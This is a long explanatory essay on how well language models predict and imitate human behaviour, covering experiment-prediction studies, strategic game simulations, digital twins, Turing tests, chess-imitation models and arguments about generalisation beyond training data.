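Published experiments are a poor test of prediction because a language model may have read about them during training, a problem researchers call leakage. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers, with more trouble on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Some of that accuracy may come from memory. If each experiment had two possible outcomes, a model that remembered 60% of the results and guessed the rest at random would be right 80% of the time, but only half the time on experiments nobody had run.

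Training on reports of similar experiments isn't leakage, since human forecasters also learn from such reports. Leakage occurs only when the training text contains the answer to the test question, which may appear in a textbook or news story instead of the original paper. Manning and Horton note that formal guarantees from existing data would require human results that played no part in building the model, and they consider this impossible to ensure in practice.

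Testers can avoid results the model may have seen in training by using ones that became public after the training text was collected, or by inventing new material. TechRadar's *Researchers found GPT-4 could anticipate human responses* describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted how 600 people would answer personality questions before any of them had done so. It predicted the pattern of answers across the group, which is easier than predicting each person's answers.

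### New messages in a familiar kind of survey

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) assembled an archive of 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants for *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. In a typical experiment, some participants read a message, others read a different one or none, and everybody answers the same questions. The effect of the message is the difference between the groups' average answers. The archive contained 469 such effects.

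The researchers gave GPT-4 the same materials, along with profiles of invented Americans that gave their age, education, ethnicity and politics. They then calculated each effect from the simulated answers as they would from real ones. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training text ended, so leakage can't be the main explanation. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects.

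GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an academic at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true effect. A charity could still use the model to choose the best message, but not to decide whether the campaign is worth its cost. Human forecasters overestimate effects too, as taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* points out.

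In most of this test, only the topic and message were new, while the country, the survey format and the use of written material stayed the same. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the model on 15 "megastudies", very large studies that compare many treatments at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower for these, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. taz reports that these studies involved field experiments, which would take the model further from the survey format. Accuracy also varied somewhat with the population, and Bickley notes that it was better for white and Republican samples.

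Training on earlier experiments can improve such predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on individual answers. Its predictions for entirely unseen studies were 26% closer to the human distribution of answers than before fine-tuning.

### New rules for a familiar game

Manning and Horton took a game from an existing experiment and changed its rules. In the original, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. A player who ignores the other asks for 20, which economists call level-0 reasoning. A level-1 player expects the other to ask for 20 and asks for 19, a level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on.

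Of the 108 students in the original experiment, 32% asked for 17 and 30% for 18. GPT-4o, given only the rules, asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs. Manning and Horton then wrote ten instructions, most of them describing one or more levels of reasoning, and calculated which mixture of them best matched the students' requests. In the best mixture, 47% of the simulated players varied between levels 1 and 3, and 34% between levels 0 and 5. This mixture also predicted the students' choices in two variants of the game much better than GPT-4o did without the instructions.

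Instructions with no theory behind them failed this check. When the candidates were historical figures, the procedure gave 89% of the weight to Julius Caesar and still fitted the students' choices badly. A mixture of players who each stuck to one number fitted the original game perfectly but, like the random offers in the dictator game, couldn't adapt when the payoffs changed.

In the next test, 955 online participants played four new games with different number ranges. The strategic mixture cut the prediction error by 53 to 73% compared with GPT-4o alone. In two of the games, it predicted the online players' choices better than the students' choices did. So even human data can be an imperfect guide to how different people will play under almost the same rules.

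For the largest test, Manning and Horton listed every combination of six features, including the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and 11 rules for who receives it. In some games the players compete for the bonus, and in others they can both get it, for instance if their numbers add up to an even total. This produced 883,320 distinct games, nearly all of them new. Months after building the strategic agents, they drew 1,500 of the games at random and had 4,500 people play one game each.

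For each game *s*, they compared the probabilities that the strategic agents and GPT-4o alone gave to the choices *y* of its *m* players, then averaged over the *n* sampled games:

$$\hat\Lambda_s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log\frac{P_{\text{strategic}}(y_j \mid s)}{P_{\text{alone}}(y_j \mid s)}, \qquad \bar\Lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} \hat\Lambda_s$$

The strategic agents gave the players' actual choices 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o alone did, an average log ratio of about 0.43. The ratio was 1.48 against a leading psychological model of reasoning in games and 1.38 against the Nash equilibrium, the game-theory solution in which neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. GPT-4o without the added instructions was therefore the least accurate of the three alternatives.

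These ratios are relative, so the strategic agents could predict better than the alternatives and still predict poorly. Some of the gain may come from giving more varied answers. GPT-4o on its own nearly always asked for 19 in the original game, and a logarithmic measure penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

### Why the sample supports a claim about those games only

Manning and Horton's random draw works like an opinion poll. Pollsters who draw 1,500 names at random from a list of 883,320 voters can estimate the opinion of the whole list, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. Likewise, the average over 1,500 games estimates the average over the whole family. The standard error is about σ/√*n*, where *n* is the number of games drawn and σ measures how much the estimated advantage varies from game to game. Three players per game are enough because, once each game has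 a few players, adding games improves the estimate more than adding players does.

This holds even if the agents do very well in some games and badly in others, since the sample includes both kinds. It requires every game in the family to have had a known chance of selection, but no theory of why people choose as they do.

The draw was uneven because of a mistake in removing duplicates. The seven bonus rules that don't use one of the six features accounted for about 60% of the draws, although by my arithmetic they make up only about 30% of the distinct games. Manning and Horton report that the agents' advantage doesn't depend much on the bonus rule, so the uneven draw probably changes little.

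Manning and Horton's result covers only the family of games from which their experiment drew. It doesn't cover games with three players, or games in which players talk first or try again after seeing the outcome, because these had no chance of being selected. The result is also an average, so the strategic instructions could make predictions worse for some kind of game within the family. And it applies to people like the experiment's online participants, making their first attempt at a game.

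### Profiles moved between games

In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed the rules within three families of games, then tried moving from one family to another. The families were the money-request games; public-goods games, in which each player decides how much to put into a shared account that benefits everyone; and a bargaining game in which three players trade chips.

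Na and colleagues had one language model read the records of earlier players and rate features of their behaviour from 0 to 10, citing evidence for each rating. For example, a player might score 8 for withdrawing contributions after others behaved badly. A second model then simulated new games with these profiles in its prompt. The researchers identified which feature helped the simulations most in the earlier games, then tested it on new people playing under new rules. In bargaining, for instance, the earlier games had two or three types of chip and the new ones had four. The human results became public only after the main models' cutoff dates, which limits the risk that the models had already seen them.

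They scored each simulation by its distance *D* from the human results, or how far one would have to move the simulated outcomes to turn them into the real ones:

$$S = 100\,\frac{D_{\text{reference}} - D}{D_{\text{reference}} - D_{\text{human}}}$$

*D*<sub>reference</sub> is the distance for an uninformed guess, and *D*<sub>human</sub> is the typical distance between two samples of people. A simulation scores 0 if it is no better than the guess and 100 if it is as good as a second human sample.

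| Game simulated under new rules | No profile | Best general-purpose persona | Profile with one feature | Profile with all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Money request | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

The general-purpose personas are ready-made descriptions of people, such as their demographic background. A single well-chosen feature did better than any of these personas. Adding the other features brought no clear benefit, and in bargaining it made the simulation clearly worse.

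Profiles were less reliable when used in a different family of games. Profiles from public-goods and bargaining games improved the money-request simulation, but neither public-goods nor money-request profiles made a clear difference to bargaining. The money-request profile scored −68.0 in public-goods games, far below both the uninformed guess and the simulation with no profile. Na and colleagues suggest that a single number may be too little information about a player to be useful in another family. The profile's content may also matter, because it describes how closely a player follows the payoffs. A simulated player might take that as advice to look after their own earnings and contribute very little to a shared account.

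Even within a family, a high score can hide errors. Na and colleagues pooled the money-request results of all games with the same bonus rule. If people ask for high numbers in one game and low numbers in another, a simulation that swaps the two would match the pooled results perfectly but be wrong about both games. When Na and colleagues scored each set of payoffs separately, the simulation with no profile did better than those with the leading profile and the complete one. The separate scores are the relevant ones for predicting how people will react to a particular change in payoffs.

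This differs from Manning and Horton's result, although both studies used human choices from the same experiment. The studies used different descriptions of people and different measures of fit, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

### A few changed letters

One study found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral judgements and people's across 464 short scenarios. The scenarios came from published research, so the model might have seen many of them. Schröder and colleagues later took 30 of them, changed the meaning of each by altering a few words or even a single letter, and had both people and models rate the old and new versions. These are some of the average ratings, where negative numbers mean the action was judged wrong.

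| Original and changed wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Closing the lift before an elderly *neighbour* / *mosquito* gets in | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying *things for oneself* / *food for one's children* | 2.56 / −0.32 | 3.70 / 3.81 |
| *Breaking* / *taking* a wounded fighter's hand to get information | −2.30 / −1.16 | −3.94 / −2.59 |

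In the first three cases, people changed their verdict but the model's barely changed. Schröder and colleagues argue that we should expect language models to generalise to similar strings of words, which may not have similar meanings. If the model had learned the usual verdict on the original scenario, this leakage would have made its answers worse, because it would have repeated that verdict for the changed scenario.

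The last row fits the pattern less well, because the model's answers shifted slightly more than people's did. Some of the changed scenarios are very odd, and the researchers wrote them to expose this weakness, so we can't use the failures to estimate how often a model would go wrong on ordinary new questions. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, but Schröder and colleagues also found notable differences between Centaur's answers and people's, and different models gave very different answers to the new items.

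According to one mathematical argument, no feasible method can find, from observations alone, a model that responds like people to every possible input. If so, every model found this way must fail on some inputs. The argument doesn't show which inputs those are, or whether anybody would want to run a study with them.

### What has to stay the same

The number of altered words is a bad measure of how new a case is. By the working definition, "shave" is far from "shame" because the act's purpose has changed, and purpose affects how people judge an act. Many of Manning and Horton's new games look less familiar on the page, but they may be closer to the original game than the "shave" case is to the "shame" case if players still work out, one or two steps ahead, what the other will do.

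This would explain why the theory helped. It specified which part of the students' behaviour the model should carry over, and the games all came from a family where that part plausibly matters. GPT-4 could also rank new messages well when the format was the same and the population was similar. Moving the money-request profile to public-goods games changed the type of interaction as well as the rules, and there the description made the model do worse.

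A description's success under new rules is therefore weak evidence that it will work in a new type of game. The evidence is weaker still when the population, the rules and the type of task all change at once.

### Copies of particular people

Some researchers keep the person the same and change the question. They build a "digital twin", a prompt containing an individual's interview or earlier survey answers, and ask the model what that person would say next. The introduction to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* describes a well-known example, in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues based their twins on two-hour interviews with 1,052 people.

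People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park's group had their participants take the same survey again two weeks later. If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, the twin scores 68/80, or 85%. The twins scored 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Hullman and colleagues cite a similar project by Olivier Toubia and colleagues, whose twins reached 88% on behavioural economics experiments.

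A model can score high on this measure without using any information about the individual. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to some question and each person repeats their answer 80% of the time. A model that answers yes for everybody is right 70% of the time, and dividing that by the 80% repeat rate gives a score of 87.5%. A fair test has to compare the twin with predictions that leave out the personal information, preferably on questions where people disagree.

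More recent results are less favourable. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they modelled. The paper that describes Park's interviews reports only modest success with social media reactions, according to its title. A twin is also harder to get right than a simulated population. Na and colleagues, for example, claim only to predict how often different outcomes occur among new players, not what each player will do.

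### Too little variety

A simulation can match people's average answer without matching how much their answers vary. When Schröder and colleagues asked about shaming the elder, people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.80, compared with 0.04 for GPT-4o-mini. With so little variation, hundreds of simulated participants may provide little more information than one.

This matters for deciding whether an effect is real. With *n* people in each of two groups and a standard deviation of *σ*, researchers usually divide the difference between the group averages by its standard error:

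$$z = \frac{\text{difference}}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}$$

A *z* value above about 2 counts as statistically significant. If the averages of two groups of 100 people differ by 0.2 points and the standard deviation is 2, *z* is 0.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the simulated answers have the same difference but a standard deviation of only 0.2, *z* is 7.

Too little variety could therefore be one reason for the false alarms that Hullman and colleagues describe. Cui and colleagues tested language models on 156 published studies. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people were significant in the simulations. *The AI interviewer* cites another count from this project, in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, where one factor changes the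 effect of another, as when a tax reminder works better on the young than on the old.

Hullman and colleagues see simulations as useful for choosing which studies to run on people. To draw firm conclusions, they recommend combining simulated answers with some human ones. In the simplest version, a researcher simulates a large group, recruits a small one, and corrects the simulated average by the model's average error on the people recruited:

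$$\text{estimate} = \text{simulated average} + \text{average of (human answer} - \text{simulated answer)}$$

If the simulated average is 6.2 and the model's answers for the recruited people are 1 point too high on average, the estimate is 5.2. If the recruits are a random sample of the population of interest, this correction removes the model's bias, even when the bias is large. But the recruits have to answer under the new rules, so the model is no longer extrapolating on its own.

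The saving may also be small, because people's answers vary in ways the model can't predict. If the model's answers correlate at 0.5 with people's, the best correction of this kind makes 300 recruits about as informative as 400 would be without simulation.

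## Where have machines passed for people, and why there?

Researchers check a simulated survey against real participants' answers, but they usually rely on a judge to assess simulated conversation. Alan Turing proposed this in 1950 as the "imitation game", now usually called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden participants, a person and a machine, and decides which is the person. In many later tests, the judge talks to only one hidden participant and decides whether it is human.

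A Turing test sets in advance what counts as an acceptable copy, but the organisers choose the topic, the length, the judges and the character the machine plays. These choices determine how wide a range of situations the machine has to handle.

### Programs with an excuse

In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues tested PARRY, a program that simulated a patient with paranoia. PARRY tracked levels of fear, anger and mistrust, which rose when an interviewer touched on a sensitive subject, and it was programmed with a story about bookmakers and the Mafia. Psychiatrists interviewed the program and real patients by teletype, and other psychiatrists then read the transcripts. The readers correctly identified the program only about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

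The judges were experts, but they were conducting a psychiatric interview, which limits the topics. The diagnosis helped PARRY even more. Psychiatrists expect a paranoid patient to be suspicious and evasive, so when PARRY failed to understand a question and gave a hostile reply, the reply looked like a symptom. PARRY's success shows how much a narrow role can help a program pass for a person, but it isn't evidence about fitting a model to records, because Colby's group wrote the program's rules by hand.

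The first Loebner contest, held in Boston in 1991, openly restricted the topic of conversation. Each program and each human competitor had a single subject, and the judges, who were members of the public, had to keep to it and avoid trick questions. The winning program's subject was "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges took it for a person. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber later objected that whimsy is a good cover for replies that make no sense. Three judges also made the opposite mistake, taking a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a machine.

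In 2014 a program posing as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine fooled 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations, and news outlets announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. Kevin Korb, a computer scientist, was unimpressed because judges could attribute gaps in knowledge to the boy's age and odd English to his being a foreigner.

### Open topics

Large language models made it possible to drop the restrictions on topic. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a public online test in which judges took GPT-4, with its best prompt, for a person in 49.7% of games. They judged real people to be human in 66% of games and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports rates of 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people in a controlled five-minute version.

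They then used Turing's three-way form of the test, which lets the judge compare the machine directly with a real person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first released in 2025) reports the results. One version of each model received an instruction to convince the judge that it was human, some background such as recent news, and little else. Another also received a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of five-minute games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

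| System | Student judges | Online judges | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A perfect copy would win half its games, because the judge could only guess. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so judges did notice a difference between it and the real people, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. This is good evidence that the model met the judges' expectations of a person, but weaker evidence that it copied people accurately, since the people it competed with evidently wrote differently.

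Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, and it doubled GPT-4.5's score. A shy character can give short answers, which leave fewer chances for mistakes. This is a milder form of PARRY's advantage, because shyness doesn't excuse nonsense. The persona probably also suppresses the polished manner that developers give their assistants in post-training.

Every system did worse with the students, who shared a university with the people they were trying to identify. The judges in both groups were amateurs and lost nothing by being wrong. A typical conversation had only eight messages.

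Jones and Bergen therefore ran another test in which every game lasted 15 minutes and a typical conversation had 22 messages. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that with a persona, GPT-5 won 59% of these games and LLaMa 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA. LLaMa had won a similar share of the five-minute games overall, but 65% of those with judges from the online pool, which supplied all the judges for the longer games. So the extra time may have helped the judges somewhat, though not enough to identify the person reliably.

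### Finnish judges

These tests were all in English, the language with the most training text. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-way test in Finnish and predicted that the model, ChatGPT 5.2, would fail. Their prediction was reasonable, since everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In an earlier imitation game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority.

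The 36 judges could ask whatever they liked. In their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, about what guessing would produce. With so few judges, the true success rate could still be about two in three. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each on average. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, so that a difference in length wouldn't reveal which answer was the machine's.

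Judges did worst when they relied on language. In 23 of the 178 rounds, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and only two of those verdicts were correct. Asking about memories, feelings and tastes worked a little better. Segersven and Henttonen created the model's persona by describing the experiment to the model and asking it for a suitable prompt. It produced a Finn aged 18 to 35 who forgets details and sometimes dodges questions.

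A machine no longer has to be restricted to one topic to pass for a person in a short typed conversation with a stranger. But a stranger can judge only whether some person could have written the replies, so the machine can pass by imitating almost anyone.

### Judges who know the person

A machine has less freedom when it copies one particular person. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) used about a decade of a volunteer's private messages to build several simulations of that person. When strangers were asked which replies seemed human, they chose some of the simulated ones at least as often as the real ones. Seven acquaintances judged whether the replies sounded like the volunteer, and they chose the real ones most often. These results show that seeming human is weak evidence that a machine sounds like a particular person, although the groups of judges were very small.

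Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested a machine imitation of Wellyanto in live conversation. He supplied an archive of 434,085 messages, 39% of which he had sent, along with a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. With each new turn in the chat, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the most relevant old messages. Twenty of Wellyanto's friends and colleagues acted as judges. In 7 of 10 rounds, they chose the machine over a friend who was impersonating him, and in 13 of 20 they chose Wellyanto himself over the machine.

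Neither result differs reliably from chance. The friends may have had little to go on. In a separate test with only human players, judges who knew each other well picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds. The chats lasted up to ten minutes and had set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules discouraged personal questions unrelated to the topic, since asking what somebody gave you for your last birthday would end the game at once. This also discouraged judges from asking about the part of a person's life that an archive is most likely to lack.

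### Where the chess models stop

In chess, a machine is judged against the moves people actually played, so a charming persona doesn't help. The lowest version of the original Maia, trained on games by players rated about 1100, had a best match rate of 50.8%. That was only about two percentage points below the top version's, which was trained on games by players rated about 1900. The average rating on Lichess, the website that supplied the games, was 1525, and a tenth of players were above 2000.

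Maia's accuracy fell when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested it on players stronger than any in its training data, although its top version still predicted moves better than the best ordinary engines. Its successor, Maia-2, uses one network for all levels. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), it sorts players into 11 bands, with everyone rated 2000 or more in the highest. It would therefore make the same prediction for a good amateur as for the world champion in the same position against the same class of opponent.

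*UniMaia* (2026) explains that Maia-3 replaced the bands with a continuous scale. Monroe and colleagues also adjusted Maia-3's training sample so that every skill level counted equally, because most available games come from mid-level players. Maia-3's match rate of 57.1% comes from 884,049 positions in blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game.

The standard tests leave out moves made in severe time trouble. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg dropped any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left, and they excluded the fastest kinds of game. Hurried moves are still part of how people play chess, and people probably depart most from their usual habits when they are about to run out of time, though leaving these moves out makes sense if one regards them as noise.

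Within these limits, the models copy a typical player of a given strength. Copying one particular player takes more data. *Matilda* cites work in which further training on a player's own games raised the match rate by four or five percentage points, but only for players with at least 5,000 recorded games. With about 1,000 games, the further training didn't work, and the ordinary Maia was often better. A newer method needs only about 20 games because it starts from similar players. In the same way, logs from other drivers could help to predict how one driver behaves on ice.

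### A machine that only looks things up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any Turing test of fixed length by looking up its replies. Its builders write a sensible reply for every point in every conversation a judge could have with it. At each turn, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. Block used the example to argue that good conversation doesn't prove intelligence, since this machine has essentially none. The example also shows that a machine copying human conversation could in principle pass a test of limited length by coverage alone.

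In the 17th century, René Descartes argued that a machine would need a separate "organ" for each particular action, and that no machine could in practice have enough of them for all the situations of life. He called reason, by contrast, a "universal instrument". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes the passage.

We can estimate how many entries Block's table would need. The messages in Wellyanto's chats between people averaged seven words. Suppose that at each word, the judge has 20 sensible ways to continue. There are then 20<sup>7</sup> possible messages, and after *k* messages from the judge the table needs

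$$20^{7k}$$

entries for that turn. The machine's own replies don't add to the number, because the table fixes them.

| Messages from the judge | Entries needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 4 (a typical five-minute test) | 2.7 × 10<sup>36</sup> |
| 11 (a typical 15-minute test) | 1.5 × 10<sup>100</sup> |

The largest collections of training text have tens of trillions of words, or a few times 10<sup>13</sup>. A table of opening messages is therefore feasible, but a table for a whole five-minute test is not. A table for 15 minutes would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms. The figure of 20 ways to continue at each word is a guess, but even with five, the five-minute table would need about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, roughly a million for every word of training text.

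Restricting the topic shrinks the table. If there are only three ways to continue at each point, four messages need about 23 trillion entries. Programs like PARRY needed far fewer because they looked for key words and treated many different messages alike.

GPT-4.5 can't have passed by looking up whole conversations, so it must have generalised from its training text, but it need not have extrapolated in the working sense. A conversation can be worded in a new way and still resemble thousands of recorded ones in everything that affects how a person would reply. Small talk is like that, and it was the judges' most common approach, used in 61% of the five-minute games.

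### Collins on social context

Some critics think that machines will always be confined to narrow domains, however much human behaviour people record. In the 1990s, the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguished two kinds of action. People try to do some things the same way each time, such as saluting or swinging a golf club. Other actions, such as greeting a friend or writing a love letter, require different behaviour depending on the social situation. Repeating the same behaviour can then change the action, as it would if someone sent the same love letter every week.

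A machine can copy a salute by reproducing the movements. Collins argues that it can't copy a greeting this way, because no fixed movement or wording makes something a greeting. Greeting someone requires knowing what would count as a greeting in that situation, which people learn by living in a society. If machines don't take part in social life, they can't learn this, and they will succeed only where behaviour can stay the same or where people make allowances for them.

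People often make these allowances without noticing. Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, gives the example of converting his height of 69 inches into centimetres. The calculator displays 175.26, and he rounds this to 175 without thinking, because nobody's height is that exact. He calls this "repair", and people also do it for one another when they make sense of mumbled or broken speech. Collins thinks the great step for AI would be to repair what people say, instead of relying on people to repair its output, and that only a demanding Turing test would detect this ability.

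Collins says that deep learning works so well because it absorbs language from the internet, and he even counts the racism and sexism it picks up as a sign that it can be socialised. But he thinks it lacks the social world that people haven't written down. He illustrates this with the sentence "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small". To translate it into French, one has to know that "it" is the suitcase. By 2020 machines were getting around 90% of such puzzles right, but Collins replied that people can always invent new ones.

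Machines' conversations since 2023 count against the strong form of this argument, that one must take part in a society to pass as a member of it. The Finnish test is especially awkward for the argument because it comes from a research tradition that Collins helped to found. Colloquial speech is also a good example of behaviour that depends on the social situation, and the model managed it well enough to mislead native speakers.

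The weaker form has held up better. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the facts and slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions. Few judges did so, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Still, a demanding test of repair would consist largely of odd and broken messages, whereas the reported successes come mostly from polite small talk.

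### Landgrebe and Smith on complexity

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a more mathematical argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, summarises their argument. Human-level intelligence in a machine would require software that emulates the human "neurocognitive system", which would require a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves. But the brain is a complex system, and nobody can build an adequate predictive model of one, so they conclude that human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

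Landgrebe and Smith give two main reasons why complex systems are hard to model. Averages over time and across cases lose essential information about these systems, and what the systems do next depends on much more than their last step or two. The driver who slows down after a speeding fine is a simple example of both, since the average driver hasn't just been fined and the current view of the road doesn't show the fine. Landgrebe and Smith say that for language "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

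Rapaport replies that this shows at most that the task is impossible in practice with the mathematics now in use. A proof of impossibility would have to rule out every other kind of model, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and the book doesn't do that. He also points out that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining complex systems as unpredictable, which makes part of their argument true by definition. The experts they cite on complex systems, he adds, consider such systems "algorithmic".

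Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith's argument demands perfection. An emulation has to work in the same way as the original, whereas a simulation only has to produce similar results. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable either. Rapaport thinks a machine only has to come within the range of human ability, which an imperfect model might do.

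The conversation tests support Rapaport on this point. The models that passed are statistical and learned from samples of text, the method that Landgrebe and Smith consider inadequate for language. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a few minutes of chat isn't mastery of language, and they more or less have to, because they also hold that mastering language would be sufficient for general intelligence. Their point about the missing distribution also has some merit, because the world people talk about keeps changing. Jones and Bergen had to add news to their prompts that was too recent to be in the training text.

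A machine can pass for a person without predicting what any particular person would say. When a judge asks about your weekend, thousands of answers would do. Chess shows how much harder prediction is. If Maia-3's successes were independent from move to move, it would correctly predict 20 consecutive moves by the same player about once in 74,000 attempts. Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about prediction therefore remain relevant to a machine that has to say or do exactly what one particular person would, though a machine that only has to seem human to a stranger can avoid the problem.

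## Have models trained on most recorded text outgrown the limit?

A large language model is first trained to imitate people by predicting what they would write. By late 2026, the best models could work out the rules of puzzle games without instructions, and they had answered mathematical questions that no person had answered. These results look like the kind of extrapolation that machines that copy people are supposed to be bad at, but they have at least three possible explanations.

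The simplest explanation is coverage. Developers have collected so much text that most questions people ask resemble something in it. A model that fails outside its observed domain would then seem general because people rarely test it there. If so, its accuracy should depend on how many similar examples the text contains, and it should fail on tasks unlike anything in the text.

Models may instead have learned procedures. A child who can carry digits can add two ten-digit numbers that nobody has added before. There are nearly 10<sup>20</sup> such pairs, far too many for any text to list, so a model that adds them reliably can't be looking up the answers. If models have learned procedures, their accuracy should depend little on how common a question is, and they should be able to combine familiar steps in new ways. They would still fail at a task that needed a step they couldn't have learned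 from the text.

The models may instead have largely stopped copying people. After training a model to predict the next word, developers let it attempt problems and reward the attempts that succeed. If this explains the gains, they should be largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games, and they could include answers that no person has found. There would be no reason to expect similar gains in predicting what a particular driver does on ice, because only the driver's behaviour can show whether the prediction was right.

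A single model may recall capital cities, do sums by applying a procedure, and owe its programming skill to practice. The competing explanations therefore have to be compared separately for each success.

### Familiar tasks with changed rules

In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, where you carry at nine instead of ten, the answer is 100. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared how language models did on familiar tasks and on versions with a changed rule, which need much the same skill but appear far less often in text. It separately checked whether the models understood the new rule.

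GPT-4 and the other models did substantially worse on the changed versions, whether or not the prompt told them to reason step by step, but they mostly did better than chance. GPT-4 showed this gap even though it usually passed the check on the new rule. If the models had only been recalling answers, they should have been guessing in base nine, and if they had fully grasped carrying, the gap should have been small, so neither explanation fits well alone. People also make more mistakes in base nine, and part of the gap may come from lack of practice.

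*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested whether language models' accuracy depends on how common the task and the answer are. One test used ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online, while most other shifts are rare but no harder to apply. The models did much better with a shift of 13. GPT-4 also decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was unlikely.

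A reliable procedure for shifting letters would work equally well on any sentence, so these results favour the explanation based on coverage. Still, the paper calls it remarkable that a system for predicting the next word can decode such messages at all.

The same researchers later tested o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 as its first reasoning model. It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But o1 was still more accurate when the task or the answer was common, and it wrote less reasoning before answering. Training by trial and reward seems to have reduced the model's dependence on familiar material without removing it.

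### Reasoning in a closed world

Outsiders can rarely be sure that a task is new to a commercial model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this problem by training models from scratch on artificial puzzles. A "chain of thought" is the steps that a model writes out before its answer.

The puzzles apply simple operations to strings of letters, such as moving each letter along the alphabet or rotating the letters' order. The researchers wrote all of the training data, so they could vary the task, the length of the problem and the format of the question one at a time. The models reasoned well on puzzles like those in training and badly on the others, and the researchers concluded that the models' reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

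Suppose a model was trained on examples of shifting the letters twice or rotating them twice, but never on a shift followed by a rotation. Somebody who understood both operations could do them in either order. If the model can't, it has probably learned what the worked examples look like without learning the operations as separate steps.

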